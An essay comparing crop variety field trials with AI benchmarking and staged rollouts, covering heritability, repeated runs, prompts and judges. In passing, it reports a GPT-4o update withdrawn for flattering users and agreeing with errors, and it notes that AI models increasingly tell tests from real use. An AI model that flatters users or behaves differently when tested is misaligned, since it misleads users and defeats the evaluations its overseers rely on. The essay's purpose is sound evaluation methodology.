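# Crop field trials as a model for testing and releasing AI systems in stages

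## How crop varieties are tested and how AI systems are rolled out

In a crop variety trial, breeders or testing agencies grow several varieties of one crop side by side, usually at many sites and over several years, to find out which of them farmers should grow. In a staged rollout, a developer releases an AI system to successively larger or more varied groups of users, deciding before each expansion whether to proceed. The two practices have separate histories, but both require people to measure performance in a few settings and then make decisions about many others. A wheat variety that ranks first on a research station in a wet year may rank third on a dry farm in the next county. Similarly, an AI model that outperforms another on a standard set of questions may do worse when a hospital uses both with its own instructions and software. Agronomists have worked on this problem for about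 a century, and their basic methods are largely settled. AI evaluation is much younger, and it is unclear how much of the agronomists' practice would be useful there.

### Uneven ground

In 1910, Mercer and Hall, two researchers at the Rothamsted experimental station in England, took an acre of wheat that looked uniform, treated it all alike and harvested it as 500 small plots. The statistician Fisher (1932) reported in *Principles of Plot Experimentation in Relation to the Statistical Interpretation* that, even after smoothing out very local fluctuations, the yield ranged from about 27 bushels per acre in the poor parts to about 37 in the rich ones, a difference of about 30 per cent of the mean. If a breeder had sown two equally good varieties, one on the rich part and the other on the poor part, the first would have appeared better.

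Fisher came to Rothamsted in 1919 to make sense of decades of accumulated records. Webster and Lark (2018) recount that he soon saw a problem with one of the old experiments, on the Park Grass meadow. It had no repeated plots, so he could not tell how variable the response to any treatment was. Fisher (1926) set out the remedy in *The arrangement of field experiments*. It was meant to make comparisons more precise and to provide a valid measure of the remaining error, two aims that experimenters had tended to confuse.

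Werner (2022), in *Design and analysis of field trials*, a manual for plant breeders, illustrates the method with nine varieties in three blocks. One possible arrangement, with a letter for each variety, looks like this:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block 1 | F | B | H | A | I | D | C | G | E |
| Block 2 | C | I | E | G | B | A | H | F | D |
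| Block 3 | H | D | A | F | C | E | G | B | I |

Each cell is a plot, the piece of ground on which one variety grows. Each row is a block, a group of plots on similar soil, and holds one replicate, a full set of the nine varieties. The experimenter draws lots for the order of the varieties within each block.

If block 1 lies on better soil and every plot in it yields half a tonne per hectare more, the differences between the nine varieties' averages do not change, because each variety has one plot in that block. Only unevenness within a block can still distort the comparison. Fisher used this to answer the objection that accuracy must stop improving at some point because more replicates need more land, and more land is more uneven. The added unevenness lies between blocks, so it does not affect the comparison.

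With replication, the average of three plots depends less on the luck of any one of them. Researchers can also use the scatter among plots of the same variety, after allowing for differences between blocks, to estimate how large a gap between two varieties chance alone could produce. They randomise the order of varieties within each block because neighbouring plots resemble each other and a fixed order could bias the comparison. If variety A were always next to the hedge, it would have the same advantage or handicap in all three blocks, and averaging would not remove it. Randomisation also makes the measured scatter a fair sample of the errors that affect the comparison.

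William Gosset, who published as "Student", objected to drawing lots and defended regular layouts such as alternating strips, which can balance a steady drift in fertility better than many random draws do. Fisher replied that such layouts give no valid estimate of error. Speed (1990), in *Introduction to "The Arrangement of Field Experiments"*, sides with Student on the practical point, judging that the gain in precision was worth more than the loss of theoretical validity. Randomisation nevertheless prevailed. Historians still disagree a little about who pioneered it, but Berry reports general agreement that Fisher did the most to establish it.

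### From one field to many

A more damaging criticism in Speed is that Fisher chose to control the error within a field, which is often far smaller than the variation from year to year at one location or from location to location in one year. A well-designed field trial therefore gives a precise answer about one field in one year, but farmers need to know how a variety will perform in other fields in later years. According to Werner, adding replicate plots in one environment (one site in one season) makes the estimate more precise for that environment only. Improving the estimate for the target population of environments, meaning all the farms and future seasons in which farmers will grow the variety, requires repeating the trial across environments.

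According to FAO, the United Nations' food and agriculture agency, a regional trial typically compares 6 to 15 varieties at 5 to 10 locations, with 2 to 4 replicates at each. Trials of annual crops should run for two or preferably three years. The sites should span the main growing areas and farming practices, but organisers tend to put them where cooperating institutes and farmers are. Formulas for the variance of a trial mean can help organisers divide a budget among sites, years and replicates. As a rule of thumb, FAO prefers adding sites and years to adding replicates. Early in a breeding programme, breeders test a large number of candidates in one or a few places, often on single plots. They then test the few they keep at many locations over several years, before official rules determine which varieties may be sold.

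Trials in different places and years differ in soil, weather and often the varieties being tested. Organisers therefore include a check, a known variety that is grown in every trial. For example, one new wheat variety might yield 7.0 tonnes per hectare at a wet site and another 5.0 at a dry one, a difference due more to rain than to the varieties. If the check yielded 6.8 at the wet site and 4.2 at the dry one, the second new variety has the larger margin over it, 0.8 against 0.2. The comparison is imperfect because the check also does better in some environments than in others.

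Genotype-by-environment interaction occurs when differences between varieties change in size or direction from one environment to another. Werner's model treats an observed yield as the sum of an overall mean, a lasting effect of the variety, an effect of the environment shared by all varieties, an interaction specific to that variety and environment, and residual error. If the interaction changes only the size of the differences, the same variety ranks first everywhere, but if it reverses the ranking, which agronomists call crossover interaction, the best choice depends on the place or the year.

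In Italian wheat trials of the 1990s, according to figures reproduced by FAO, the variety Pascal outyielded Genio over two years, averaging 6.42 tonnes per hectare to Genio's 6.28 across 14 locations. Over four other years at the same locations, Genio led by 6.70 to 6.40. Only the second difference was larger than statistical error, so the first two years did not show which variety was better. Anyone who chose Pascal for its higher two-year average would have chosen the variety that yielded less in the other four years, even though that average came from 14 locations.

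*AgroDesign* (2026), which presents a software package for analysing field trials, gives the usual rule for acting on such results. Strong interaction between variety and environment calls for separate recommendations by environment, while weak interaction permits one overall ranking. In its worked example of four varieties in four environments, the interaction is not statistically significant (p = 0.535), so the paper recommends one variety for all four environments. This is a little hasty, because failing to detect an interaction in a small data set is weaker evidence than showing that any interaction is too small to matter.

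### The AI side

An AI model is a computer program, now usually a trained one, that turns inputs into outputs. People seldom use a model on its own. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the model from the AI system, which combines one or more models with other components such as a chat interface. A scaffold is software that wraps a model to help it with a task, for instance by giving it a calculator or splitting the work among several calls to the model. The deployment context is everything around the model in use: the users and their task, the instructions, tools and surrounding software, and the period of use.

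Developers compare models mainly on benchmarks, which are standard tests with a fixed way of scoring. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) describes a "release gate" that uses benchmark scores, regression tests and safety audits as evidence for promoting a version into service. The gate's settings include the rollout policy. A benchmark may contain thousands of varied questions, but it usually poses them under one standard set-up, so its average score is rather like a crop yield from a well-run research station. In *CIRCLE*, Schwartz, Westling and colleagues (2026) object that evaluators often treat context as noise to eliminate. They propose field tests that produce comparable evidence across sites, and they want to count differences between settings as a finding. Crop trials have a similar aim, though the paper's stated models are industrial testing and participatory research.

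Between the benchmark and full release, a developer can test a system in shadow mode and in a staged rollout. In shadow mode, the new system runs on live inputs, and engineers compare its outputs with those of the system in service. Nobody acts on the new system's outputs, so the method is safe but cannot show how people would respond to them. A staged rollout does show this, because it gives the system to real users, perhaps one per cent of them at first, then ten, then all. Breeders discard candidates as they add sites, whereas a rollout generally starts with one candidate and enlarges its audience. If the tenfold larger audience resembles the first one, the developer has in effect added replicates at a single site.

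### Where the parts correspond

Very few authors have set crop trials beside AI releases, and the pairings below are inferences from how the two fields work.

| Crop trial | AI counterpart | Closeness of the match |
|---|---|---|
| Variety | Model version | Good, as long as the version stays fixed |
| Plot | One trial unit: a task, a conversation, a user or a team that receives one version | Loose; units may influence each other |
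| Site | Setting of use, e.g. one clinic or one firm | Fair; the operator can alter the setting at will |
| Season | Period of use | Weak |
| Check variety | The model already in service | Fair; users have already adapted to it |

Seasons are the part of a crop trial that fits AI use worst. Weather varies around a climate that changes slowly, so past seasons are a reasonable sample of future ones, and FAO suggests checking for unusual test years by comparing their weather with long-term records. AI use has no such long-term record. Users learn what a model is good for, employers rewrite its instructions, and the tools around it change. These changes accumulate rather than averaging out as good and bad summers do, so three successive quarters of data on a chatbot are closer to three points on a trend than to three draws from a stable distribution. A period of AI use also has no natural length,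 whereas a crop season has a single harvest.

Matching crop varieties to model versions takes care, because a product can keep its name after the model behind it changes. *M-CARE* (Jeong, 2026) reports that OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025 and withdrew the update within days, after users complained that the model flattered them and agreed with plain errors. A trial that recorded only the product's name would have treated the two versions as one variety.

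The table omits two more differences. First, Bengio and colleagues report that AI models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, whereas wheat does not grow differently because it is in a trial. Randomising the test questions does not address this problem, though a trial on live inputs might. Second, the target population is harder to define for AI. Breeders can map the farms that grow a crop, but in what Bengio and colleagues call open-ended domains, developers typically cannot foresee every way people will use a system, let alone estimate how common each will be.

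### The nearest earlier work

Researchers have borrowed from biology for AI before, though for other purposes. *An evolutionary perspective on modes of learning in Transformers* (2025) compares learning in transformers, the type of network behind most current language models, to development in the water flea *Daphnia*. The flea grows a protective helmet when it detects chemical traces of predators, while a genetically identical flea without those traces grows none. Similarly, according to the paper, a model's output depends on its fixed weights (the numbers set during training) and on the context in the prompt. The paper is about how models learn and does not discuss evaluation.

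*Model Medicine* (Jeong, March 2026) is closer to a variety trial. It borrows the idea of gene-environment interaction from behavioural genetics. Its "Four Shell Model" likens a model's weights, called the Core, to DNA. Nested layers called Shells surround the Core: the hardware, the explicit instructions (including any persona), and the changing environment of tools, circumstances and conversation history. Behaviour arises from the Core and Shells together, so the same instruction may help one model and hamper another.

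The evidence comes from a simulated economy in which AI agents trade, negotiate and try to survive. Jeong ran four models as 720 agents, which made 24,923 decisions. The model had the largest effect on survival rates (F = 9.20, p = 0.00005) in an analysis by model and language. Language had no significant effect of its own (p = 0.235), but its interaction with the model was significant (F = 2.99, p = 0.039). Personas produced larger contrasts. Agents running on the small model Mistral 7B survived 95 per cent of the time as a "Citizen" and 15 per cent as a "Merchant", while survival rates for those on Claude Haiku hardly varied between personas. This is model-by-context interaction, the AI counterpart of the interaction agronomists measure. But a p-value of 0.039 from four models in one simulated world is modest support for a general claim, and a significant interaction does not by itself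 show that any ranking reversed.

Jeong concedes in the follow-up that these experiments changed several variables at once, so nobody could isolate the effect of any single layer, and adds a test that changes only one. Two copies of Claude Haiku 4.5 played a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if neither does. They cooperated about 95 per cent of the time over ten matches without special instructions, and about 20 per cent of the time over ten matches with competitive instructions. In chess, the model largely ignored its instructions. The prisoner's dilemma result shows a clear effect of context on one model, but it is equivalent to a field trial of one variety at two sites. Detecting an interaction between variety and site requires growing at least two varieties at both.

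A third paper in the series has the opposite gap. Jeong (2026), in *MTI*, profiles ten small models for traits such as compliance and resistance to stress, but all under the same minimal set-up, like a trial of ten crop varieties at one site. The paper lists testing each model in several contexts as future work.

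## How many sites, seasons and repeats a trial needs

FAO's rule of thumb, that extra sites and years are worth more than extra replicates, follows from a short formula. The formula gives the heritability of a trial mean, which is the share of the variation between variety averages that reflects lasting differences between the varieties. At 1, every gap in the results would reappear in other fields and other years. At 0, the results would be luck. For a trial at s sites in y years, with r plots of each variety at each site in each year, the heritability is

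h² = V / (V + VS/s + VY/y + VSY/(s·y) + E/(s·y·r))

V, VS, VY, VSY and E are variance components. Each measures the part of the total variation in yield that comes from one source. (Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, and variances from independent sources add up.)

| Term | Source of variation | Example | What shrinks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| V | Lasting differences between varieties | One variety yields more almost everywhere | Nothing; the trial exists to find it |
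| VS/s | Variety by site | A variety suits the heavy soil of one site every year | More sites |
| VY/y | Variety by year | A rust-resistant variety gains everywhere in a bad year for rust | More years |
| VSY/(s·y) | Variety by site by year | A late frost catches one variety in flower at one site | More sites or more years |
| E/(s·y·r) | Plot error | One plot lies on a wet patch | More plots of any kind |

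The number of replicates, r, appears only in the last term, so adding plots at a site does not change the three interaction terms.

There is no term for sites or years alone, because a wet summer, like a fertile block, raises the yields of all the varieties together. These shared effects can be large. *50 years of rice breeding in Bangladesh* attributes about 64 per cent of the variation in winter rice yields to sites, years and their combinations, and only 8 per cent to varieties. For winter wheat in German official trials from 1983 to 2014, *Breeding progress, environmental variation and correlation of winter wheat yield and quality* puts the varieties' share at 9 per cent. Yields are hard to forecast when varieties account for so little of the variation, but varieties grown side by side can still be compared fairly.

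### What 216 plots can buy

Utz and Laidig (1989), in *Genetic and Environmental Variability of Yields*, estimated the components for 16 crops from 7 to 11 years of official West German variety trials. Averaged over six cereals, V, VS, VY, VSY and E stood in the ratio 1 : 0.3 : 0.4 : 1.4 : 2.5. With one plot of each variety nothing averages out, and the heritability is 1 / (1 + 0.3 + 0.4 + 1.4 + 2.5), or 0.18. Applying the formula to other designs gives these results:

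| Sites | Years | Replicates | Plots per variety | Heritability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.29 |
| 1 | 1 | 216 | 216 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.32 |
| 12 | 3 | 2 | 72 | 0.81 |
| 12 | 3 | 6 | 216 | 0.83 |
| 36 | 3 | 2 | 216 | 0.86 |
| 12 | 6 | 3 | 216 | 0.89 |

A thousand plots at one site in one year nearly eliminate the plot-error term, but the interactions still add 2.1 to the denominator, so the heritability cannot rise above 1/3.1, or 0.32. Utz and Laidig equate this trial with single plots at two sites in the same year. The equivalence is only approximate, since the formula gives 0.29 for two sites and 0.36 for three, but the thousand plots are still no more informative than single plots at two or three well-separated sites.

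The old German standard for cereals was 12 sites, 3 years and 6 replicates, or 216 plots of each variety, which gave a heritability of 0.83. Most of the remaining uncertainty came from the years, since VY/3 is 0.13 and the other three terms together come to less than 0.08. Cutting the replicates from six to two would have saved two thirds of the plots and lowered the heritability to 0.81. A trial confined to one year cannot exceed 0.71 even with unlimited sites, and one confined to a single site cannot exceed 0.77 however long it runs. Utz and Laidig consider a heritability above 0.8 desirable for recommending varieties and conclude that reaching it takes several sites and several years.

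If the number of site-years is fixed, the best ratio of sites to years is VS/VY. For these cereals that means three sites for every four years. No agency would accept that, because each added year keeps a good variety from farmers for another season, whereas sites can run in parallel.

Crops varied widely around these averages. For forage peas, heritability was 0.50 with one plot and 0.95 with the full design. For spring wheat, the figures were 0.10 and 0.64, so even the full design fell well short of 0.8. The components are also hard to estimate. In winter wheat, the estimate of VY ranged from 1.0 to 8.6 over six overlapping three-year periods. With the other components at their averages, the standard design would have a heritability of 0.91 at the lower value and 0.73 at the higher. Still, VSY was again by far the largest of the three interactions in the Bangladeshi rice trials, and in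 winter rice it was about twice V.

### Oats in Canada

Field trials are expensive enough that the number of plots matters. Yan (2021), in *Estimation of the Optimal Number of Replicates in Crop Variety Trials*, puts the cost of one plot in Canada at 40 to 50 Canadian dollars, so a trial of 30 varieties at 10 sites with 4 replicates costs 48,000 to 60,000 dollars. Ontario's cereals committee required four replicates, while the committees of other provinces required three. Yan used oat trials from 2015 to 2019, with 36 lines each year, to test whether two would be enough.

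The number of replicates needed depended on whether Yan analysed the trials separately or together. Yan first calculated how many replicates each trial would need to reach a heritability of 0.75 within its own field. The Ontario trials needed about four on average, which seemed to support the committee. Yan then analysed the sites together, with a target of 75 per cent of the heritability that unlimited replicates at those sites could achieve. About one replicate per site was enough in Ontario, and about two were enough in the other provinces after Yan excluded two failed trials. A line grown once at each of five sites already has five plots, and adding more plots at those sites cannot remove the differences between sites.

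The second target is relative, so a trial that meets it with one replicate is not necessarily good. In Ontario in 2017, unlimited replicates at the five sites would have given a heritability of only 0.61. The province needed about nine sites that year, according to Yan's formula. The analysis also treats each year separately, which mixes VY with V and makes the heritabilities look higher than they would for a forecast of later years.

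Yan checked the result by ranking the oat lines on every possible pair of replicates. In 2015, the worst Ontario year, the ranking from two replicates had an average correlation of 0.89 with the ranking from all four, and the top line fell to fourth in one of the six pairs. This check is somewhat generous because the two replicates are also part of the four. The 2019 data allow a stricter check, which compares each pair with the other two replicates. Those correlations were 0.94 to 0.98, compared with 0.98 to 0.99 between each pair and the full set, so the result holds at least in a good year. Yan would still keep two replicates in trials whose data go to the public, because the second shows when a trial has gone wrong and gives some protection against lost plots.

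### Running the same prompt again

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same model may solve a problem on one run and fail on the next. Many testers therefore run each question several times. This resembles adding plots in one field. The extra runs average out chance differences between answers, but they don't show how the model would do on other questions.

Comparing repeated runs of a model with repeated plots is an inference, but the arithmetic is the same. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) ran 16 models on 99 recent programming problems, five times with each of two prompts, and had an automatic judge check all 15,840 programs. They write the variance of a model's score as (B + W/R)/N, where N is the number of problems, R the number of runs per problem, B the variation between problems in the model's chance of success,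 and W the average variation between runs of one problem. R divides only W, just as r divides only the plot error. Unlimited reruns would narrow the confidence interval (the range of plausible values for the true score) by 14 per cent for the median model and by 23 per cent for the model that gained most. There was little variation to average out, because on about 80 per cent of the problems a model either passed all five runs or failed all five.

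Treating all 495 runs of a model as independent made the interval about half as wide as it should be for a claim about new problems. After correcting this, Zhou and colleagues could not tell apart the models in 12 of the 15 neighbouring pairs on their leaderboard. They used a fairly low randomness setting, and reruns would be more useful at a higher one. Reruns become worthwhile once a new, verified problem costs more than about 3.5 runs, and good problems probably cost far more than that. A few repeats are therefore sensible, much like planting a second plot once a team has driven to a distant field.

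Reruns matter more for individual verdicts than for averages. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) studies a language model judging other models' answers. An unchanged rerun moved the total by about one point but altered 21.2 per cent of outcomes on single prompts. Very many runs may also be needed before rare failures appear.

Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues distinguish two kinds of accuracy in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published in February 2026 as report AI 800-3 of the US standards institute NIST. Benchmark accuracy is performance on a fixed set of questions, and generalised accuracy is performance on all the questions that could have been in the set. They tested 22 models on three benchmarks. According to *New Report*, NIST's summary of the work, two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy. A buyer who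 treats benchmark accuracy as generalised accuracy is like someone who chooses a wheat variety for a whole county based on its results in one field.

The report's statistical models also separate variation between questions from variation in repeated answers to the same question. A group of AI models averaged roughly 83 per cent on two sets of reasoning tasks, one about small tables of data and the other about logical fallacies. Compared with the fallacy set, the table set showed more variation between questions and less in repeated answers to the same question. A tester with money for a thousand more runs should therefore lean towards adding new table questions, but has more reason to repeat the fallacy questions.

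Generalised accuracy still covers only questions like those in the benchmark, run under the same set-up. Reruns of a question are like plots within a field, but if a site means a setting in which the system is used, the whole benchmark is only one site.

### Prompts and judges

Some researchers have also varied part of the set-up. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models for uses of a plastic bottle, using 10 prompts and collecting 100 answers to each. They used an automatic scorer to rate the originality of the ideas, and they counted the ideas in each answer.

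| Source of variation | Originality | Number of ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 41% | 51% |
| Prompt | 36% | 4% |
| Model by prompt | 12% | 11% |
| Repeated answers | 11% | 34% |

If prompts count as sites, the study by Haase and colleagues is a variety trial with 12 varieties, 10 sites and 100 plots at each. The prompt's own effect, like rainfall at a site, raises or lowers all the models' scores together, so it drops out of the comparison between them. They do not calculate a heritability, but their variance shares can be used in the formula. For originality, one answer to one prompt gives a heritability of 0.64, and unlimited answers to that prompt give 0.77. One answer to each of two prompts gives 0.78. As in cereal trials, adding a second environment raises heritability more than any number of repeats in the first.

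The trade-off between more prompts and more answers per prompt is quite different for the number of ideas. Unlimited answers to one prompt give a heritability of 0.83, and single answers to five prompts are needed to exceed that. Both sets of figures are higher than a buyer should usually expect, because heritability rises with the spread among the candidates. The 12 models ranged from a small open model to some of the largest then available, while a buyer usually chooses between models that are much closer together. The study also used a single task.

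In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) broke down the error in average scores on two widely used benchmarks. On AILuminate, a safety test in which language models judge the answers, the choice of judge accounted for 44 per cent of the variance and disagreement between judges over particular items for another 17 per cent. Prompt wording and repeated runs each contributed less than half a per cent. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test scored with an answer key instead of judges, the questions accounted for about 80 per cent and all prompt-related terms together for 2.7 per cent. These are shares of the error in an average over many items and runs, so they are not comparable with the shares for single answers in the table above.

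The small figure for prompts on MMLU also depended on which prompts were included. Messing excluded a fifth wording, which did not ask for a letter as the answer and so led to many replies that broke off before giving one. Scoring those replies as wrong would have raised the prompts' share to 70 per cent. Excluding that wording is right for measuring knowledge but less clearly right for predicting performance in use, because some operators will write careless instructions.

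Ordinary confidence intervals can become less likely to contain the true value as data accumulate. A 95 per cent interval should contain it 95 times in 100. In Messing's simulations with comparisons from the website Chatbot Arena, intervals from one judge and one prompt did reasonably well with 100 comparisons, but with 2,000 they contained the true value only 78 per cent of the time. The extra data had narrowed the interval around the average for that one judge and prompt, which was not the average Messing wanted to estimate. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work, the published intervals account only for variation between reruns of the same 89 tasks, and they separate 4 of the 16 neighbouring pairs of models. Messing's intervals, which also allow for the choice of tasks and scaffold, separate none.

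Using a single judge that prefers certain models limits heritability in the same way as using a single site. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, applied the heritability formula to 42 AI systems, with judges and test items in place of sites and plots. If one judge scores everything, the system-by-judge variance stays in the denominator however many items the test contains. For MT-Bench, a set of conversation tasks, this put the ceiling on heritability at 0.60 with a pool of nine judges that included a deliberately weak one, and at 0.80 with six current ones. The ceiling almost disappeared when judges compared two answers instead of scoring each one separately, although the system whose answer came first then won 8.6 percentage points more often. Changing the measuring procedure can therefore be cheaper than enlarging the sample. However, adding judges does not test the systems in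 more settings of use, because judges are part of the measuring procedure.

Testers also have to decide how much weight to give each part of a trial. After 1984, German cereal varieties were tested at about 10 sites in their first year, 12 in the second and 30 in the third. Utz and Laidig calculated that averaging the three yearly means gave a heritability of 0.843, against 0.825 for averaging all 52 trials equally, because weighting every trial equally lets the third year's weather dominate. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), a statistical framework from the UK AI Security Institute, describes a similar problem in AI tests. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 47 per cent of 1,257 coding questions correctly and 84 per cent of 6,768 reasoning questions. Pooling the questions gives about 78 per cent, mainly because there were more reasoning questions. The framework groups answers by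 domain and puts the overall figure midway between the two scores, at about 66 per cent. Equal weights are also a choice, though, and a software firm would want a figure much closer to the coding score.

### Convenient sites

Dividing VS by s assumes that the sites are a random sample of the places where farmers will grow the crop. Utz and Laidig state this assumption for both years and sites, but it seldom holds in practice. Yan says that the sites of the oat trials were "chosen for necessity or accessibility", and accessible land often has other things in common, such as better soil or a nearby research station.

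Trials on convenient sites can look more reliable than they are. Suppose, for illustration, that two thirds of the VS in German cereals reflected a difference between research stations and ordinary farms, and that all 12 sites were stations. The 12 sites would count as one for this part of the variation, and the real heritability of the standard design, judged by performance on farms in general, would fall from 0.83 to 0.72. The calculated heritability would rise to 0.86, because the analyst could not distinguish a variety that does well on every station from one that does well everywhere. Adding stations would raise the calculated figure further, but the real one could never exceed 0.75.

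*Reconciling yield gains in agronomic trials with returns under African smallholder conditions* (Laajaj, Macours and colleagues, 2020) reports on trials of fertiliser packages for maize and soybean with 336 farmers in 48 Kenyan villages. The organisers asked each community to nominate good farmers, as is common practice, but also chose a similar number at random. The researchers then estimated the yield gains for representative farmers by restoring failed crops to the data and adjusting for differences in management, soil and the farmers themselves. After these adjustments, the gain for soybean was no longer distinguishable from zero, while the gain for maize stayed high. Applying the same discount to both crops' trial results would therefore have been wrong for at least one of them.

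Choosing the farmers at random would have solved only part of the problem, because both nominated and randomly chosen farmers took better care of their trial plots than of their other fields. The two groups managed their trial plots about equally well. The estimates for real conditions come from a statistical model, since nobody can observe how a farmer in a trial would have behaved outside it.

Organisers can also distort the sample afterwards by dropping bad results. *Field Phenotyping Strategies and Breeding for Adaptation of Rice to Drought* warns against excluding trials that did poorly because of drought and against growing the crop only at experiment stations, which often have water. Yan's exclusion of two failed oat trials is easier to defend because their data were poor. But the two cases can be hard to tell apart when bad weather made the plots uneven.

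AI testers rely on convenience at least as much. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks and found that 12.3 per cent took their items only from readily available data, while another 27.0 per cent did so in part. Only 7.0 per cent relied entirely on random sampling. The paper illustrates the risk with AIME, a mathematics exam that students sit without calculators. AIME questions use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a high score does not predict how well a model will handle large numbers. Adding more AIME questions would make the score more precise without correcting this problem.

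Benchmarks also cover occupations unevenly. Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, matched 43 benchmarks for AI agents, with 72,342 tasks, to American occupations. The tasks cluster in computing and mathematics, which account for 7.6 per cent of employment. Management work is 88 per cent digital by their estimate but supplies 1.4 per cent of the examples, and legal work supplies 0.3 per cent. They attribute this largely to "methodological convenience", since programming tasks are easy to state and check. They acknowledge that software skills may help in other jobs, but the benchmarks don't measure how much.

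Most of these estimates don't account for variation over time. Haase and colleagues collected all their answers in December 2025, and Zhou and colleagues ran their models over about two weeks. Each study therefore covers one period (y = 1 in the formula), and neither can separate differences between models that are specific to that period from lasting ones. For cereals, using a single period would by itself limit heritability to 0.71. How much it lowers heritability for AI is unknown, and dividing by y might not be the right correction because periods of AI use follow a trend.

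None of the AI studies here compares the same models across separate clinics or firms, so they don't provide the model-by-setting variance needed to calculate how many settings a trial should include. A developer could estimate it with a pilot that runs at least two models in each of several settings. Under Yan's rule for crops, the number of settings needed would then be three times the ratio of VS to V, which came to between three and nine sites for Ontario's oats, depending on the year. An estimate from a few settings would be at least as unsteady as the estimates for winter wheat, and it would apply only to settings like those in the pilot.

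## How to describe a ranking that changes with the environment

Variance components measure how much the differences between varieties change from one environment to another, but a farmer can't use them to decide which variety to sow where. To work that out, agronomists look for patterns in the individual results. Their methods need only a table of results by candidate and condition, so AI testers could use them too, though this is an inference from crop practice. The invented table below gives the percentage of tasks that three AI models complete in each of four contexts.

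| Model | Short chat | Long documents | Tool use | Non-English support | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 86 | 60 | 80 | 79 |
| B | 82 | 80 | 78 | 80 | 80 |
| C | 88 | 70 | 72 | 62 | 73 |
| Context mean | 86.7 | 78.7 | 70.0 | 74.0 | 77.3 |

B has the highest mean, so a leaderboard that ranked the models by their averages would put it first.

### Leads that shrink and leads that reverse

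Outside tool use, A always beats C, by 2 points in short chat, 16 in long documents and 18 in non-English support. The lead varies widely, but A is the better choice of the two in all three environments. In tool use, C leads A by 12 points. A leads B by 8 points in short chat and 6 in long documents, but B leads by 18 in tool use, and they tie in non-English support. These reversals are called crossover interaction, the kind of interaction that can change which model is the best choice.

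A crossover may leave the choice unchanged. C overtakes A in tool use, but B beats both there. For recommending varieties, FAO counts only crossovers between the best-ranking entries, whereas breeders deciding how to organise a programme should consider all the interaction. A change in the size of a lead can also matter if the better candidate costs more, since a buyer might pay extra for 16 points but not for 2. The size of such changes depends on the scale used. Success rates bunch near 100 per cent, and some of the interaction may disappear when they are converted to odds, but a crossover remains under any conversion that keeps the scores in order.

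A crossover consists of two leads in opposite directions, and chance can produce either of them. If each rate in the table came from 100 tasks, A's 8-point lead in short chat would have a 95 per cent margin of error of about 10 points, so it might be due to chance. B's 18-point lead in tool use would exceed its margin of about 13 points.

Yang, Crossa and colleagues (2009), in *Biplot Analysis of Genotype × Environment Interaction*, counted crossovers in trials of 18 winter wheat varieties at nine places in Ontario. They compared each pair of varieties at each pair of places, making 5,508 comparisons in all. Depending on the statistical test, between 3.9 and 12.2 per cent of these showed a significant crossover, and the rest of the interaction mostly changed the size of the differences between varieties rather than their order. In the invented table, 8 of the 18 such comparisons reverse,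 before any allowance for chance. Its rankings therefore reverse much more often than those of Ontario wheat, and it is no evidence of how often real AI models change rank.

### Residuals

The analysis starts by removing what the averages already explain. FAO gives the formula for the interaction residual:

residual = observed result − candidate's mean − environment's mean + overall mean

For A in tool use this is 60 − 79 − 70 + 77.3, or −11.7. From the averages alone, one would have expected A to complete 71.7 per cent of these tasks. The full set of residuals is:

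| Model | Short chat | Long documents | Tool use | Non-English support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.7 | 5.7 | −11.7 | 4.3 |
| B | −7.3 | −1.3 | 5.3 | 3.3 |
| C | 5.7 | −4.3 | 6.3 | −7.7 |

Every row and column sums to zero, apart from rounding. The residuals leave out each model's general level, so they do not rank the models. For example, C has the largest residual in tool use, but B has a higher success rate there.

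Twelve residuals are easy to read, but a trial of 18 varieties at 31 places has 558, and some of them are noise. The methods below all replace the residuals with fewer numbers, but differ in what they assume about the pattern.

### A line for each variety

In *The analysis of adaptation in a plant-breeding programme*, Finlay and Wilkinson (1963) studied 277 barley varieties at three sites in South Australia over several seasons. For each variety, they fitted a straight line relating its yield to the mean yield of all the varieties at the same site and season. They used the mean yield to grade each environment, so they didn't need to measure the rain or the soil. A variety with a slope of 1 gains as much from better conditions as the average variety, and one with a slope above 1 gains more.

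We find a model's slope by multiplying each context's distance from the overall mean (9.3, 1.3, −7.3 and −3.3) by the model's success rate there, adding up the results, and dividing by the sum of the squared distances. For A this is 248 / 153.8, or 1.61. The slopes for B and C are 0.22 and 1.17. A therefore does best in easy contexts and its success rate drops quickly in harder ones, while B's stays about the same everywhere.

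A flat line isn't necessarily good, since a model that failed at everything would have one. FAO gives the example of a variety susceptible to a disease found on high-yielding sites, which would have a low slope even if it did only moderately well on poor land.

The points may also lie far from the line. A's line predicts 73.6 per cent for non-English support, but its actual rate is 80 per cent. Eberhart and Russell (1966), in *Stability Parameters for Comparing Varieties*, therefore describe a variety by its mean, its slope and its deviations from the line. They found deviations near zero for many hybrids and extremely large ones for others. In the invented table, the squared deviations add up to 0.8 for B, 132 for A and 145 for C. The difficulty of a context therefore predicts B's rate almost exactly, but predicts A's and C's poorly.

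Fitting a single line means assuming that the only important difference between environments is how good they are on average. This assumption often fails. In FAO's analysis of 18 bread wheat varieties grown for three years at 31 Italian locations, the lines accounted for only 10 per cent of the interaction between varieties and locations. FAO suggests that an adequate model should account for a fairly high share, for example more than 30 per cent. The lines for the three AI models account for 36 per cent.

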